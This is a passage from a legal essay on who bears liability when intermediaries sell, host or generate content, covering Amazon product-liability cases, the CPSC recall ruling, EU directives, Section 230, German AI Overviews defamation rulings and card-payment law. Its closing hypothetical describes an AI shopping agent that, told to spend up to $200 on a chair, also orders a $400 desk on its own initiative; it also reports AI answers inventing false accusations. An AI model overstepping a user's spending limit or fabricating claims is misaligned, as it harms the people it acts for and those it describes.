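Judge Diana Gribbon Motz agreed with the result but doubted that it would last. Strict liability had developed when goods passed through a chain of firms that each took ownership, so an injured person could nearly always find one of them in the United States. Amazon's model removed those firms. Amazon had done nearly everything except hold title, which Motz thought was "surely no accident". She also observed that Amazon had moved nearly every such case from state to federal court, where judges hesitate to develop state law, and that this had arguably slowed the law's development.

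A rule that defines the seller as whoever holds title to the product has the advantage of being easy for businesses to follow, because a warehouse firm or courier can be sure it is not a seller. But title depends on a contract that Amazon writes and the customer has no say in.

### California and Texas

Angela Bolger paid $12.30 on Amazon for a replacement laptop battery from "E-Life", the trading name of a Hong Kong company. Amazon kept $4.87 of that. The battery exploded a few months later and put her in hospital for two weeks with burns. The Hong Kong company ignored her lawsuit, and serving papers on a Chinese company involved in the sale could have taken two to three years.

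Amazon argued that it provided an online marketplace and logistics, and that E-Life had chosen, priced and sold the battery. Bolger argued that Amazon, whatever its role was called, was a link in the chain that brought the battery to her. The California Court of Appeal agreed with her in August 2020. It relied on two 1960s cases about firms that were not sellers in the ordinary sense. One had passed on an order for a fuse, and the other had supplied tires from stock. The court also relied on the reasons given in *Vandermark*, all of which applied to Amazon at least as well as to a car dealer.

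The case supports the argument that marketplaces can prevent accidents. Amazon had noticed a cluster of safety reports about the company's laptop batteries and blocked its account before Bolger's battery exploded, but it did not warn her until months after the explosion. It later began asking new battery vendors for safety certification. Amazon could reply that it took these steps without a court holding it strictly liable. But it sent the warning after Bolger had sued, so it is hard to say how much it would have done without the lawsuit.

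In *Loomis v Amazon* (2021), another California appeal court went further. Kisha Loomis was burned when a hoverboard she had bought for her son caught fire while charging. Amazon again argued that it was neither the manufacturer nor the seller, and this time the vendor had arranged the shipping, so Amazon had never handled the product. The court still held that Amazon's role could make it liable and sent the case back for trial. The law firm Horvitz & Levy notes that Justice John Wiley, in a separate opinion, tied the result to the aim of minimizing the social cost of accidents. On that reasoning, liability belongs with whoever can prevent accidents most cheaply, regardless of who owned the hoverboard.

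The Texas Supreme Court took Amazon's side later that year, in a case about a toddler who had swallowed a battery from a replacement television remote. The Fifth Circuit (2020), the federal appeals court for the region, had asked it to decide whether Amazon was a seller under Texas law. Texas generally protects retailers that did not make the product, but not if the manufacturer is beyond the reach of its courts. The child's mother, Morgan McMillan, therefore needed only to show that Amazon was a seller, which the Texas statute defines as a business that distributes a product or otherwise places it in the stream of commerce. She argued that Amazon met this definition by storing the remote, taking payment and shipping it. Amazon argued that a seller must first own the product.

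The majority held that when a product reaches the consumer through a sale, its sellers are those who gave up title to it along the way. Amazon never had title, so it was not liable, although it had stored and shipped the remote. The judges left any change to the legislature. A Californian burned by a vendor's product therefore has a claim against Amazon that a Texan with the same injury does not. In 2021 Amazon also began paying many claims of up to $1,000 for injury or damage from vendors' products in every state, which would cover minor property damage but not a long hospital stay.

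### Amazon as a distributor

Federal recall law uses a wider set of terms. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can order a manufacturer, distributor or retailer to warn the public about a hazardous product and offer a remedy. In 2021 it brought a case against Amazon over carbon monoxide detectors that did not work, hair dryers without protection against electrocution and children's sleepwear that broke flammability rules. The case covered more than 400,000 items that had gone through Fulfilled by Amazon.

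Amazon did not dispute that the products were dangerous but argued that the Act exempted it as a third-party logistics provider, a firm that solely receives, holds or transports goods it does not own. In July 2024 the CPSC decided unanimously that Amazon was a distributor. The ruling, quoted by Consumer Reports, cited Amazon's control over pricing, payment, customer service and returns. The CPSC also found Amazon's response inadequate. Amazon had sent the original buyers messages about "potential" safety issues and given them store credit, but this gave nobody a reason to return or destroy the products and did not reach people who had received them as gifts.

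Amazon (2025) sued in March 2025. In its complaint, it noted that the CPSC's then acting chairman had conceded that the statute was "not perfectly clear" on the point, and it objected that the agency had pursued one company instead of making a rule for all. That objection has some force, since other firms with similar warehouses could learn their duties only by watching Amazon's case. Settlement talks continued into 2026, according to Product Safety Letter's *Amazon-CPSC Settlement Pushed Back to at Least April* (2026). On 24 November 2026 the federal court in Maryland ruled for the CPSC and dismissed Amazon's challenge. Morningstar's *Judge Dismisses Amazon Challenge to Consumer Product Safety Commission Orders* (2026) reports that Amazon said it was reviewing its options. An appeal would go to the court that decided the headlamp case, but that case involved a different statute.

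The ruling makes Amazon responsible for recalls but does not compensate injured people, so a Texan shocked by a hair dryer is no better placed to sue than before.

### The garage and the private owner

In Europe the question first came up over a used car that Sabrina Wathelet bought from a Belgian garage for €4,000. Within months the engine failed, and the garage repaired it and billed her €2,000. When she refused to pay, the garage said it had only been selling the car for a private owner. This mattered because EU law gives buyers a guarantee against defects when they buy from a business, but not from a private person.

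In 2016 the Court of Justice held that a business acting for a private owner can count as the seller if it has not properly told the consumer who the owner is. This applies whether or not the owner pays the business. National courts must consider how actively the business took part in the sale, how it presented the goods and how the buyer behaved.

The garage had no title to the car, so under the Maryland rule it would not have been a seller. The European test protects the buyer's reasonable belief about who the seller is, but it would not necessarily make Amazon a seller. Most vendors on Amazon's marketplace are businesses, so the buyer already has a guarantee, at least in law, and the page names the vendor in a "sold by" line. Bolger saw such a line and still believed she had bought her battery from Amazon. It is unclear whether a European court would consider the line sufficient to tell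 buyers that Amazon is not the seller.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The guarantee in Wathelet's case covers the cost of a defective car. Separate EU rules cover injuries, and since 1985 they have made both the manufacturer and the firm that imports the product into the EU strictly liable. Other suppliers were liable only if nobody could identify the producer and they did not name it or their own supplier within a reasonable time. The 1985 rules did not provide for a foreign manufacturer that sells directly to consumers through a website.

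A new Product Liability Directive replaces the EU's old rules for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Britain keeps its 1987 Act, which is based on the old directive. The new directive sets the order in which an injured person can look for someone to sue in the EU. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer is liable, and so is any representative the manufacturer has appointed in the EU. If there is neither, the fulfilment service provider is liable. This is a firm that does at least two of the tasks of storing, packing, addressing and dispatching goods it does not own. Under these rules, Amazon would have been liable for Dream Light's headlamp in the EU if Dream Light had no importer or representative there.

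An online marketplace that does none of these things can still be liable if it both presented the product in a way that would lead an average consumer to believe that the marketplace, or a trader under its control, was supplying it, and failed to name a responsible firm in the EU within a month of the injured person's request. A marketplace can avoid liability by keeping good records, which is what Roth had hoped strict liability would encourage Amazon to do.

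The directive also settles a long argument by treating software as a product, including AI systems and software supplied to consumers for free in the course of business. The developer is liable as a manufacturer if a defect causes death, injury, damage to private property or loss of personal data. The developer is not liable for purely financial losses, such as paying too much for a kettle.

### A charger that an AI agent chose

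Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to buy a phone charger for under $20. The agent picks a $14 one from a Chinese manufacturer on a large marketplace, and the marketplace ships it from its own warehouse. The charger catches fire, damages her kitchen and burns a friend staying with her.

In the United States, the woman and the friend can both sue the manufacturer without having a contract with it. The friend can sue despite having bought nothing, and the woman's injury claim would survive even if a court decided that the agent had no authority to place the order. Here the decline of privity, the requirement of such a contract, solved a problem with AI agents decades in advance. The practical difficulty is finding the manufacturer and making it pay.

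The claim against the marketplace depends on the state. The buyer could sue it in California but would lose in Texas. They would probably also lose in Maryland, unless its courts accept Judge Motz's invitation to change the law, and the question is unsettled in Pennsylvania. The agent's involvement should matter little. The judges in *Bolger* did mention that Amazon had attracted the customer to its site, which the marketplace would not have done here, but it still stored the charger, took the money and shipped it.

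Nobody has settled whether the company behind the AI agent could be liable too. Under the title rule, it is not a seller unless it buys the charger and resells it. A California court would consider whether the company was part of the business of bringing the charger to market. If the agent used the shop's ordinary web pages and the company had no dealings with the vendor, the company looks more like a friend who ran an errand, and it has no continuing relationship through which to pass the cost of liability back to the vendor. If it earns a commission from the vendor or the marketplace, it looks much more like a sales agent. In 1982 a Pennsylvania court held that a sales agent who passed on orders for linseed oil could be strictly liable, even though it never owned or handled the oil.

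The four factors also support arguments on both sides. An AI company can more easily than one shopper refuse to order chargers that lack safety certification, check recall lists and spread the cost over millions of users. But as long as the woman can sue the marketplace, the AI company is not her only source of compensation. She could still sue the AI company for negligence, for example if its agent ordered a charger that was already on a public recall list, but she would have to prove carelessness, as MacPherson did.

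The claim against the marketplace would be simpler in the EU if the same charger were placed on the market in 2027. If the manufacturer had no importer or representative in the EU, the marketplace would be liable because it stored and shipped the charger. If the vendor had posted it from Shenzhen instead, the marketplace's liability would depend on what an average consumer would have believed from how the marketplace presented the product. The woman saw only the agent's message that her charger was on its way, and the directive does not specify whether a court should judge that message or the product page she never saw.

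She might also claim that the agent itself was a defective product, since it is software and its job was to buy something safe. The developer's best defence would rely on a 2021 Court of Justice judgment about an Austrian newspaper. Its herbal column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who did so had a toxic reaction. The Court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, and the new directive's preamble also states that information is not a product. An agent that only recommended the charger would be in much the same position as the column. But an agent that ordered it has done more than give information, and a court could reasonably treat its failure to check a recall list as a defect in the software.

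Even then, the date might matter, because an agent on the market before 9 December 2026 falls under the old rules, which do not mention software, until its developer substantially modifies it. Developers update these systems every few months, so the woman's lawyer may have to establish which version ordered the charger and how much it differed from the one before.

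## When a host is not liable for what others sell or say

Amazon's immunity defence failed in the headlamp case because the claim concerned a sale, but the same defence has ended many other lawsuits early, before anyone looked closely at what the website did.

Host immunity protects an intermediary from liability for content or offers that others supply. The usual justification is that a host handles far more material than it can check, and would reject a lot of harmless material if it were liable for all of it. But immunity also prevents victims from recovering damages from the host, which is often the only defendant with money. Legislators have therefore tended to want something from the host in exchange.

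### What the host gives in return

The Wheeler-Lea Act of 1938 spared publishers the penalty for false advertising if they told the FTC, when asked, who had placed the advertisement. The rule survives in the U.S. Code (2022). To qualify, publishers must supply the "name and post-office address" of a manufacturer, seller or agency "residing in the United States". A publisher that sells the advertised product itself gets no exemption. Congress later put the same arrangement into the Code's textile labelling rules.

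An honest newspaper could meet the condition with almost no effort, since it had to know its advertisers to bill them. In return, the FTC got the name of an offender it could pursue.

In 1995, a New York judge ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's post accusing a brokerage firm of fraud, because Prodigy moderated its message boards and so acted like a publisher. This made it legally safer for a service to leave everything up than to moderate. Congress removed this problem in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Act, which provides that nobody who runs an "interactive computer service", which includes almost any website, "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information from another provider. The protection does not cover federal criminal charges or intellectual property claims.

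A 1997 case showed how broad this immunity was. A hoaxer posted advertisements on AOL for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran received many abusive calls and repeatedly asked AOL to act. A federal appeals court held AOL immune even though it knew about the posts, reasoning that if complaints could make a service liable, it would delete whatever anyone complained about. Zeran also said that AOL's poor records had made the hoaxer impossible to identify, but the court did not consider that point.

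The EU chose a middle course in its E-Commerce Directive of 2000. A host is not liable for illegal material it stores for others if it does not know about the material and removes it quickly once it does. Governments may not require hosts to monitor everything, but courts can still order them to end a particular infringement. The DSA took over these rules in 2024, and Britain kept its own version.

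Suppose a dealer advertises useless pills as a cure for diabetes. A newspaper in 1938 could escape punishment by naming the dealer. A European website can escape liability by deleting the advertisement once someone shows it that the pills are useless. An American website can ignore the complaint. A court may order it to hand over what it knows about the dealer, but Section 230 does not require it to collect that information.

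### How a host loses its protection

Section 230 protects a host only against claims about information that someone else provided. The U.S. Code (2017) defines the provider of information as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. Read literally, that could include a website that corrects a seller's spelling. Courts have instead asked whether the host materially contributed to what makes the content illegal.

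Roommates.com, a site for people looking for shared housing, required its users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and then matched them on the answers. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that the site had helped develop the discriminatory listings and was not immune for them, though it remained immune for whatever users wrote in a blank comments box. A year later another court ruled for the FTC against Accusearch, a website that sold people's private telephone records. Outside researchers had obtained the records, but Accusearch had paid them to do it.

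A host may also be liable for its own deceptive conduct. LeadClick managed a network of freelance marketers who earned commissions by sending customers to LeanSpa, a seller of weight-loss products. Some marketers set up fake news sites on which invented reporters praised the products. LeadClick's staff knew this, suggested edits to some of the pages and bought space on real news sites to advertise the fake ones. In 2016 a federal appeals court in New York held LeadClick liable for deception because it knew about the fake sites and either took part in the scheme or had authority to control it. Section 230 did not protect LeadClick, because it had helped to develop the content and the FTC was pursuing it for its own acts. It had to pay $11.9 million.

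European courts look at how actively the host behaves. L'Oréal sued eBay over counterfeit cosmetics and goods that L'Oréal had not intended for sale in Europe. In 2011 the Court of Justice held that eBay could store sellers' offers, set the terms of its service, charge for it and give customers general information without losing its protection from liability. It would lose that protection if it took an "active role" that gave it knowledge of the offers or control over them, for instance by promoting them or optimising their presentation. Even a passive host would lose protection if it knew of facts from which a careful business should have realised that an offer was illegal.

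Taken literally, optimising the presentation of offers includes the ranking that every marketplace does. The Court backed away from that reading in 2021, in cases about YouTube and a file-sharing service. It held that automatic indexing and recommendations do not by themselves show that a host knows about particular illegal items. The DSA's preamble includes the same position.

Under Article 6(3) of the DSA, a marketplace loses its protection, for consumer law only, if it presents an offer or enables the sale in a way that would lead an average consumer to believe that the marketplace itself, or someone under its control, is the supplier. The preamble's examples include hiding the trader's name until after the purchase and marketing the product under the marketplace's own name. The Belgian garage case took the same approach, treating as the seller whoever the buyer could reasonably believe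 was selling.

A host that loses immunity is not automatically liable. The buyer still has to show that the host is liable under a specific rule, such as the ban on misleading practices or the strict liability of certain suppliers for defective goods.

### The red-soled shoes

Christian Louboutin has an EU trade mark on the red soles of its high-heeled shoes. It sued Amazon in Luxembourg and Belgium because outside vendors were advertising red-soled shoes on Amazon's sites without Louboutin's permission. The case was about direct trade mark infringement, so the Court of Justice did not have to rule on host immunity, but it did have to decide whose offer a listing is, which is much the same question.

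Earlier judgments supported Amazon's position. In *L'Oréal* the Court had said that sellers, not eBay, use the trade marks in sellers' listings, and in 2020 it had held that merely storing infringing perfume for a vendor did not count as use. The Court's Advocate General recommended the same result here, reasoning that attentive users know the difference between Amazon's goods and a vendor's.

The Court disagreed in December 2022. A German regional court judgment applying the ruling, LG Berlin II (2026), sets out the test. The operator itself uses the trade mark if a normally informed and reasonably attentive user would connect it with the operator's own services, especially if that user might think the operator was selling the goods on its own account. It counts against the operator to display its own offers and the vendors' offers in the same format, put its logo on all of them, and store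 and ship the vendors' goods. National courts must apply this test to the actual pages.

The case is hard because the uniform layout that might confuse shoppers also makes the site easy to use. Under this test, a marketplace that only hosts other people's offers, as eBay mostly did, is less likely to be liable than one that mixes them with its own. Amazon could cheaply reduce its risk by making the vendor's name more prominent, but some customers would probably become more cautious about buying.

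### Making sellers traceable

Lawmakers have since returned to something like the bargain of 1938. Under Article 30 of the DSA, a marketplace must collect a trader's name, address, identity document and payment details before letting the trader sell to consumers in the EU. The marketplace must also make reasonable efforts to check this information and show buyers the trader's main contact details. If the marketplace learns that a product was illegal, Article 32 requires it to tell everyone who bought the product in the past six months. Amazon did not warn Angela Bolger about her laptop battery until months after it exploded. Small marketplaces are exempt from these duties.

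In June 2025 the European Commission made commitments by the marketplace AliExpress legally binding, including some on tracing traders. In December 2025 the Court of Justice held that the operator of a Romanian classified advertising site must check who is placing an advertisement that contains sensitive personal data before publishing it, and that host immunity does not excuse a failure to do so.

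The American equivalent, the INFORM Consumers Act, took effect on 27 June 2023. Marketplaces must collect, verify and in many cases disclose the identity of their "high-volume" sellers. The Fashion Law's *Temu to Pay $2M in First-Ever INFORM Consumers Act Case* defines these as sellers with at least 200 transactions and $5,000 in revenue. According to the Justice Department, marketplaces must also let consumers report suspicious activity online and by telephone.

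Greenberg Traurig's *First INFORM Consumers Act Enforcement* reports that the FTC brought its first case under the INFORM Consumers Act on 5 September 2025, against the marketplace Temu. The FTC alleged, among other things, that order confirmations and account histories did not give sellers' full names and addresses. Three days later a court entered an agreed order with a $2 million penalty. ArentFox Schiff's *First INFORM Consumers Act Enforcement Action Results in $2 Million Penalty* says the FTC had written to Temu before the Act took effect, explaining its requirements. The result is modest, since the first case took more than two years and the penalty was small for a company of Temu's size.

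The INFORM Consumers Act would not help every buyer either. A marketplace need not identify a vendor who sells only 150 dog collars at $20 each, because 150 transactions and $3,000 in revenue fall below the Act's thresholds. Knowing the seller's name also helps a buyer only if a court can make the seller pay. Bolger had the name of the Hong Kong company that sold her the battery, and it ignored her lawsuit. The 1938 exemption was written for advertisers living in the United States, but a marketplace can satisfy the INFORM Consumers Act with the accurate address of an insolvent firm in Shenzhen.

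### Growing markets and missing defendants

*Section 230* (2019), a summary by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls the statute the core promoter of free speech and innovation online. For shoppers, the best example of this speech is probably the customer review. A plumber with a bad review has a strong incentive to threaten the website. If the website could be liable, it would often delete the review, even if it was true, and buyers would lose information that no seller would give them.

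The other argument for immunity is that a lawsuit is expensive even when the host wins. Suppose a marketplace earns $2 from each listing, and one listing in 100,000 leads to a lawsuit. If the marketplace spends $15,000 on lawyers and a judge dismisses the suit at the start, the cost is 15 cents per listing. If it wins only after disclosure of documents and a trial, at a cost of $150,000, that rises to $1.50. Supporters of immunity therefore objected strongly in August 2026, when the federal appeals court for the western states ruled in a case against Meta that a company denied protection under Section 230 cannot appeal at once. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that courts had already been gradually weakening the statute for several years.

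Buyers of sports memorabilia with forged autographs sued eBay, arguing that it had vouched for the dealers by giving them good ratings and a "Power Sellers" badge. In 2002 a California appeal court held eBay immune under Section 230, partly because the ratings and the badge only summarised feedback from other users. The buyers could still sue the dealers if they could find them. In Heather Oberdorf's case against Amazon, the panel treated Amazon as the seller of her dog collar but held that Section 230 barred her claim that Amazon should have added a warning to the listing.

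Immunity very likely helped review sites and small forums. It is less clear that marketplaces needed the unconditional American version, since eBay and Amazon also grew large in Europe, where a host had to act once it knew of illegal content. That comparison is imperfect because both companies had already grown under American law. But a marketplace that takes a percentage of every sale can pay for more checking than a forum with no income. A proposal from Senator Warner's office makes roughly this distinction. It would remove immunity where a host has accepted payment to make the content available, which would affect most marketplaces and few forums.

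### When software writes the answer

An AI assistant that recommends a jacket usually draws on other people's pages about it, so its operator may argue that the recommendation is third-party content. In the United States, that argument would rest on Section 230, whose definition of covered services includes tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content." A summary digests content, and the California court treated eBay's badge as a summary of what others had said.

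The argument against immunity is that an AI model composes new sentences, so its operator is at least partly responsible for creating them. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that AI-generated text goes beyond picking and digesting, and would not be protected. The definition also describes only who counts as a service, and does not make the service's own words somebody else's. The reading against immunity seems better, particularly when the model makes up a fact that is on none of its source pages.

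American courts have so far decided the main cases on grounds other than Section 230. In 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a radio host was accused of embezzlement. The judge relied partly on ChatGPT's warnings that it could be wrong, and OpenAI had not invoked Section 230. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck's suit over false statements by Google's AI go ahead, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). That ruling did not decide whether Google is liable.

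Two German courts reached different results within a few days of each other in cases about Google's AI Overviews. When people searched for a Munich publishing house and the word for "scam", which Google suggested, the overview answered "Yes" and accused the publisher of luring customers into subscription traps. The overview wrongly associated the publisher with unrelated firms, and none of the linked pages made that connection.

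On 28 May 2026 Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop making most of these claims. It held that Google could not use the DSA's host immunity because the overview was Google's own statement. The software had produced new conclusions in new wording, and only Google could influence how it worked. Google replied that users could check the links. The court thought that a newspaper could not excuse a false headline by pointing to the article below it, and that the overview gave readers no reason to doubt its claims.

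The court was also concerned that nobody else would be liable. The publisher could not sue the websites Google had relied on, because they had not made these claims. If Google were required to act only on obvious errors, the publisher would have no remedy. Roth had made a similar point about Amazon and the vanished vendor. The Munich court added that checking an overview against its sources is feasible, unlike checking the whole web, and that people could use the internet well without overviews.

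A perfume company brought the Berlin case, which was decided on 1 June. People who asked Google for "scent twins" of the company's perfumes received AI answers naming cheaper imitations, with links to the sellers. LG Berlin II applied the *Louboutin* test and rejected the claim. It held that a reasonably attentive user sees the answer as a new format for search results and does not think Google is selling or promoting the perfumes. It also found no sign that Google favored its own advertisers, and gave no weight to the sponsored products shown above some of the answers.

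In *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), the law firm SKW Schwarz compares the rulings and considers them compatible, because the Munich text went beyond its sources and the Berlin text mostly did not. The cases also involved different law, since the Berlin court was deciding whether Google had used a trade mark. Another firm, Grünecker, prefers the Berlin approach. Its *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) argues that search engines have always processed information automatically, and that treating every generated answer as the provider's own would encourage providers to suppress too much. That worry is fair for answers that stick to their sources, but weaker for invented claims, which have no value to the reader.

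Whether a shopping agent's operator is liable would depend largely on what went wrong. If the agent repeats a shop's false claim that a jacket is waterproof, and attributes it to the shop, an American operator has a good case for immunity. A European operator would have more difficulty, because the DSA protects a host that stores information at a user's request, and the shop has usually made no request of the agent. If the agent reports that reviewers wore the jacket through a week of heavy rain, and no reviewer said so, the Munich reasoning fits almost exactly.

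American courts disagree about whether choosing one item over another is the intermediary's own act. In 2019 a federal appeals court treated Facebook's recommendations as ordinary publishing, which Section 230 protects. In 2024 another held that TikTok was engaging in its own speech when it recommended a "blackout challenge" video to a ten-year-old girl, who died attempting the challenge. The Berlin court's reasoning would help an agent's operator less if the operator earned a commission from the shop the agent recommended. If the agent also buys the jacket, the customer's complaint is about a purchase, so Section 230 should matter as little as it did in the headlamp case.

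### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). By January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce the service's risks to society, including the spread of illegal content. It must also submit to independent audits and publish a repository of its advertisements.

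Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that much ChatGPT use involves no web search, and that it is still an open question whether the chat function will ever come under these rules in its own right. They think it may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess.

The designation does not determine who is responsible for a particular answer. It also does not require OpenAI to trace traders, because that duty applies to platforms where consumers make contracts with traders, not to search engines. If an agent orders a jacket through a marketplace, the marketplace should already have checked who the trader is. If it orders from an unknown shop's own website, nobody may have checked, but the agent's operator at least has a record of which shop it paid. A duty to keep that record and give it to the buyer would be about as light for the operator as the 1938 condition was for a newspaper.

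## What a consumer authorizes an intermediary to do

A buyer's agreement to a purchase depends on whether the agent had authority to commit the buyer. A record of which shop the agent paid does not show that agreement.

### Permission, appearance and theft

Actual authority is the permission a consumer gave an intermediary, as the intermediary reasonably understood it. Apparent authority exists when the consumer has done something that leads a seller to reasonably believe the intermediary has permission it does not have.

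Suppose Ruth sends a neighbor to buy a $30 hammer at a hardware store where she has an account. The neighbor has actual authority to buy the hammer, so Ruth owes $30. If the neighbor also charges a $300 drill without her permission, Ruth may still have to pay if she has settled the neighbor's bills there before, because the store had reason to think she approved. She can then try to recover the money from the neighbor. If a stranger overhears her account number and uses it to take a drill, the store bears the loss, because Ruth did nothing to mislead it.

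The House of Lords applied these ideas to household shopping in *Debenham v Mellon* (1880). A husband gave his wife an allowance for clothes and forbade her to buy on his credit. She did so anyway, and the shop sued him. He did not have to pay, because he had given her no authority and had done nothing to lead the shop to believe he had.

With an AI agent, the buyer's limits are usually stored in the AI company's app, and the shop sees only a valid card and a delivery address. The Future of Privacy Forum describes protocols that send the shop the agent's spending limit. A shop that receives a $200 limit can hardly claim it reasonably believed the limit was $600. But a shop that receives no limit has a stronger case against the buyer, so shops have little reason to ask for one.

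The American Law Institute's 2006 summary of agency law treats a computer program as a tool that cannot be a legal agent, but the company that runs the program can be one. Much of the law on card payments depends on whether the program or the company made the purchase.

### Who pays for a misused card

In the late 1960s American banks mailed millions of credit cards that nobody had requested. Thieves stole some from mailboxes, and banks billed the people whose names were on the cards. In 1970 Congress banned unsolicited cards and limited a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50. A use is unauthorized if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit from it.

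That definition gives little protection against someone the cardholder trusted. Robert Martin, an Alabama businessman, lent his American Express card to an associate and, by his account, allowed the associate to charge up to $500. Martin had also written to American Express asking it not to let the account exceed $1,000. The associate charged about $5,300. In 1978 an Alabama appeals court held Martin liable because he had handed over the card voluntarily, and the associate's broken promise did not make the charges unauthorized.

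Under the Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974, a cardholder who disputes a charge in writing within 60 days of the statement can withhold the disputed amount while the bank investigates. The bank must finish within 90 days. Grounds for dispute include unauthorized charges and goods not delivered as agreed. A cardholder can also refuse to pay the bank for defective goods, but only if the purchase cost more than $50 and took place in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of home. The location condition suited shopping in 1974 but is awkward to apply to online purchases.

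Many people who bought on credit had no card. A homeowner might sign a note promising $3,000 for aluminum siding, and the installer would sell the note to a finance company. If the siding fell off, the finance company could still demand every payment, because the law protected an innocent buyer of the note from disputes about the work. The FTC's 1975 Holder Rule requires sellers to put a notice in their credit contracts stating that whoever holds the contract is subject to the customer's claims against the seller. The homeowner can therefore stop paying and recover up to the amount already paid. The rule also applies to lenders that the seller sends customers to, but not to ordinary credit cards, which the 1974 Act covers.

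Lenders objected that they had not installed the siding and that credit would become more expensive. The FTC thought lenders were still better placed than homeowners to deal with bad installers, because a finance company that buys hundreds of notes from one installer soon learns how many of the installer's customers complain, and can stop buying.

Section 75 of Britain's Consumer Credit Act 1974 goes further. If an item costs more than £100 and no more than £30,000, the credit card issuer is liable together with the seller for breach of contract or misrepresentation. Someone who pays a £50 deposit by credit card on a £2,000 sofa can claim the full loss from the card issuer if the shop goes bankrupt. In 2007 the House of Lords held that this also covers purchases abroad. But the right depends on a link between the card issuer and the seller, and a payment that goes through another firm may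 break it. If an AI company charged the customer's card and then paid the shop itself, a British buyer could lose this protection without the buyer or the company noticing.

Debit cards take money straight from a bank account, and Congress wrote separate rules for them in the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) explains that a consumer who reports a stolen card within two business days of learning of the theft loses at most $50. After that the limit is $500, and a consumer who waits more than 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing the first theft has no limit on later losses. In one example, a consumer learns on Monday that a card was stolen, the thief spends $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, and the consumer calls the bank on Friday. The consumer bears $500, because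 a call on Wednesday would have prevented the larger purchase. If a thief uses the account without stealing a card, a consumer who reports it within the 60 days loses nothing.

A consumer's carelessness does not allow the bank to raise these amounts, even if the consumer left the card on a bus with the PIN written on it. But under the exception in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a transfer does not count as unauthorized if the consumer furnished the card to the person who made it, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorized. The official comment in Code of Federal Regulations' *12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205* gives family members as an example. If a consumer lends a cousin a debit card to withdraw $50 and the cousin withdraws $900, the consumer bears the whole loss.

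The exception has a reasonable purpose, since a bank cannot know what the cousin promised, and the consumer and the cousin could otherwise split the $900 and ask for a refund. It does not apply to people whom a fraudster tricks into revealing their account details, because they have not "furnished" those details, according to the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*.

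### Children and the fifteen-minute window

Around 2011, children began running up bills in games that their parents had downloaded for free. The law on lost and stolen cards did not fit these purchases well, since the parent had typed in the password and the child was using the parent's tablet. The FTC pursued the app stores for unfair billing instead of relying on the card rules.

When customers entered a password to approve a purchase in an app, Apple did not tell them that anyone holding the device could then buy more for 15 minutes without the password. One customer reported that her daughter had spent $2,600 in a game called *Tap Pet Hotel*. In January 2014 Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million and to obtain express, informed consent before charging for items in apps. It could still ask for consent to future charges, provided customers could withdraw it at any time.

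Joshua Wright, one of the four commissioners, dissented, arguing that the complaints came from a tiny share of Apple's sales and that the FTC had not weighed them against the convenience of entering a password once. His objection is fair against a rule requiring a password for every purchase, but weaker against a rule requiring Apple to tell customers about the window, which would have delayed other customers by a few seconds at most.

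Google settled in September 2014 for at least $19 million. Its store at first required no password for charges inside apps. Google later added a password prompt, but the prompt did not show the amount, and entering the password allowed further charges for 30 minutes without another prompt.

Amazon refused to settle, so a court decided the question. When its app store introduced in-app purchases in November 2011, it required no password, and Amazon kept 30% of each sale. In April 2016 a federal judge in Seattle ruled for the FTC without a trial. Amazon argued that parents could use parental controls and that it gave refunds. The judge found that many parents had no reason to expect charges in an app described as free, and that people who never noticed a charge could not ask for a refund. Those who did notice had to spend time getting their money back, which he considered an injury. He also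 rejected the argument that the benefit of quick purchases outweighed the harm, because Amazon could have kept them quick and still asked the account holder for consent.

The judge turned down the FTC's request for a lump sum of $26.5 million and ordered a refund process instead. When both sides dropped their appeals in 2017, more than $70 million in charges was eligible for refunds. Amazon would refund only customers who applied.

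The precedent helps people who use AI agents because it puts responsibility on the company that designs the consent screen. A monthly budget is in effect a much longer window. If the customer sets it knowingly and can cancel it, it resembles the future consent that Apple's settlement allowed. A company whose agent spends beyond the budget, or that describes a standing permission as approval for one purchase, would be in a position close to Amazon's.

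Two differences could weaken the comparison. Apple, Google and Amazon charged the customers themselves, whereas an agent that uses a shop's ordinary checkout causes the shop to make the charge. The owner of an AI agent has also asked it to shop, while the parents had not asked anyone to. The FTC could still argue that an AI company caused the injury, but it would have to prove this, whereas nobody disputed that the app stores had caused the injury in their cases.

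US payment law has its own form of standing consent, the preauthorized transfer, which requires written authorization and gives the consumer a right to stop payment. *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), limits these transfers to payments that recur "at substantially regular intervals". This covers an electricity bill but not payments by an agent that reorders milk whenever the refrigerator is nearly empty.

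### A $400 desk

Suppose a woman stores her card with an AI agent and tells it to buy an office chair for up to $200. The agent buys a $200 chair, then finds a calendar entry about her new home office and orders a $400 desk. The shop delivers both on time. She complains to her bank the next day.

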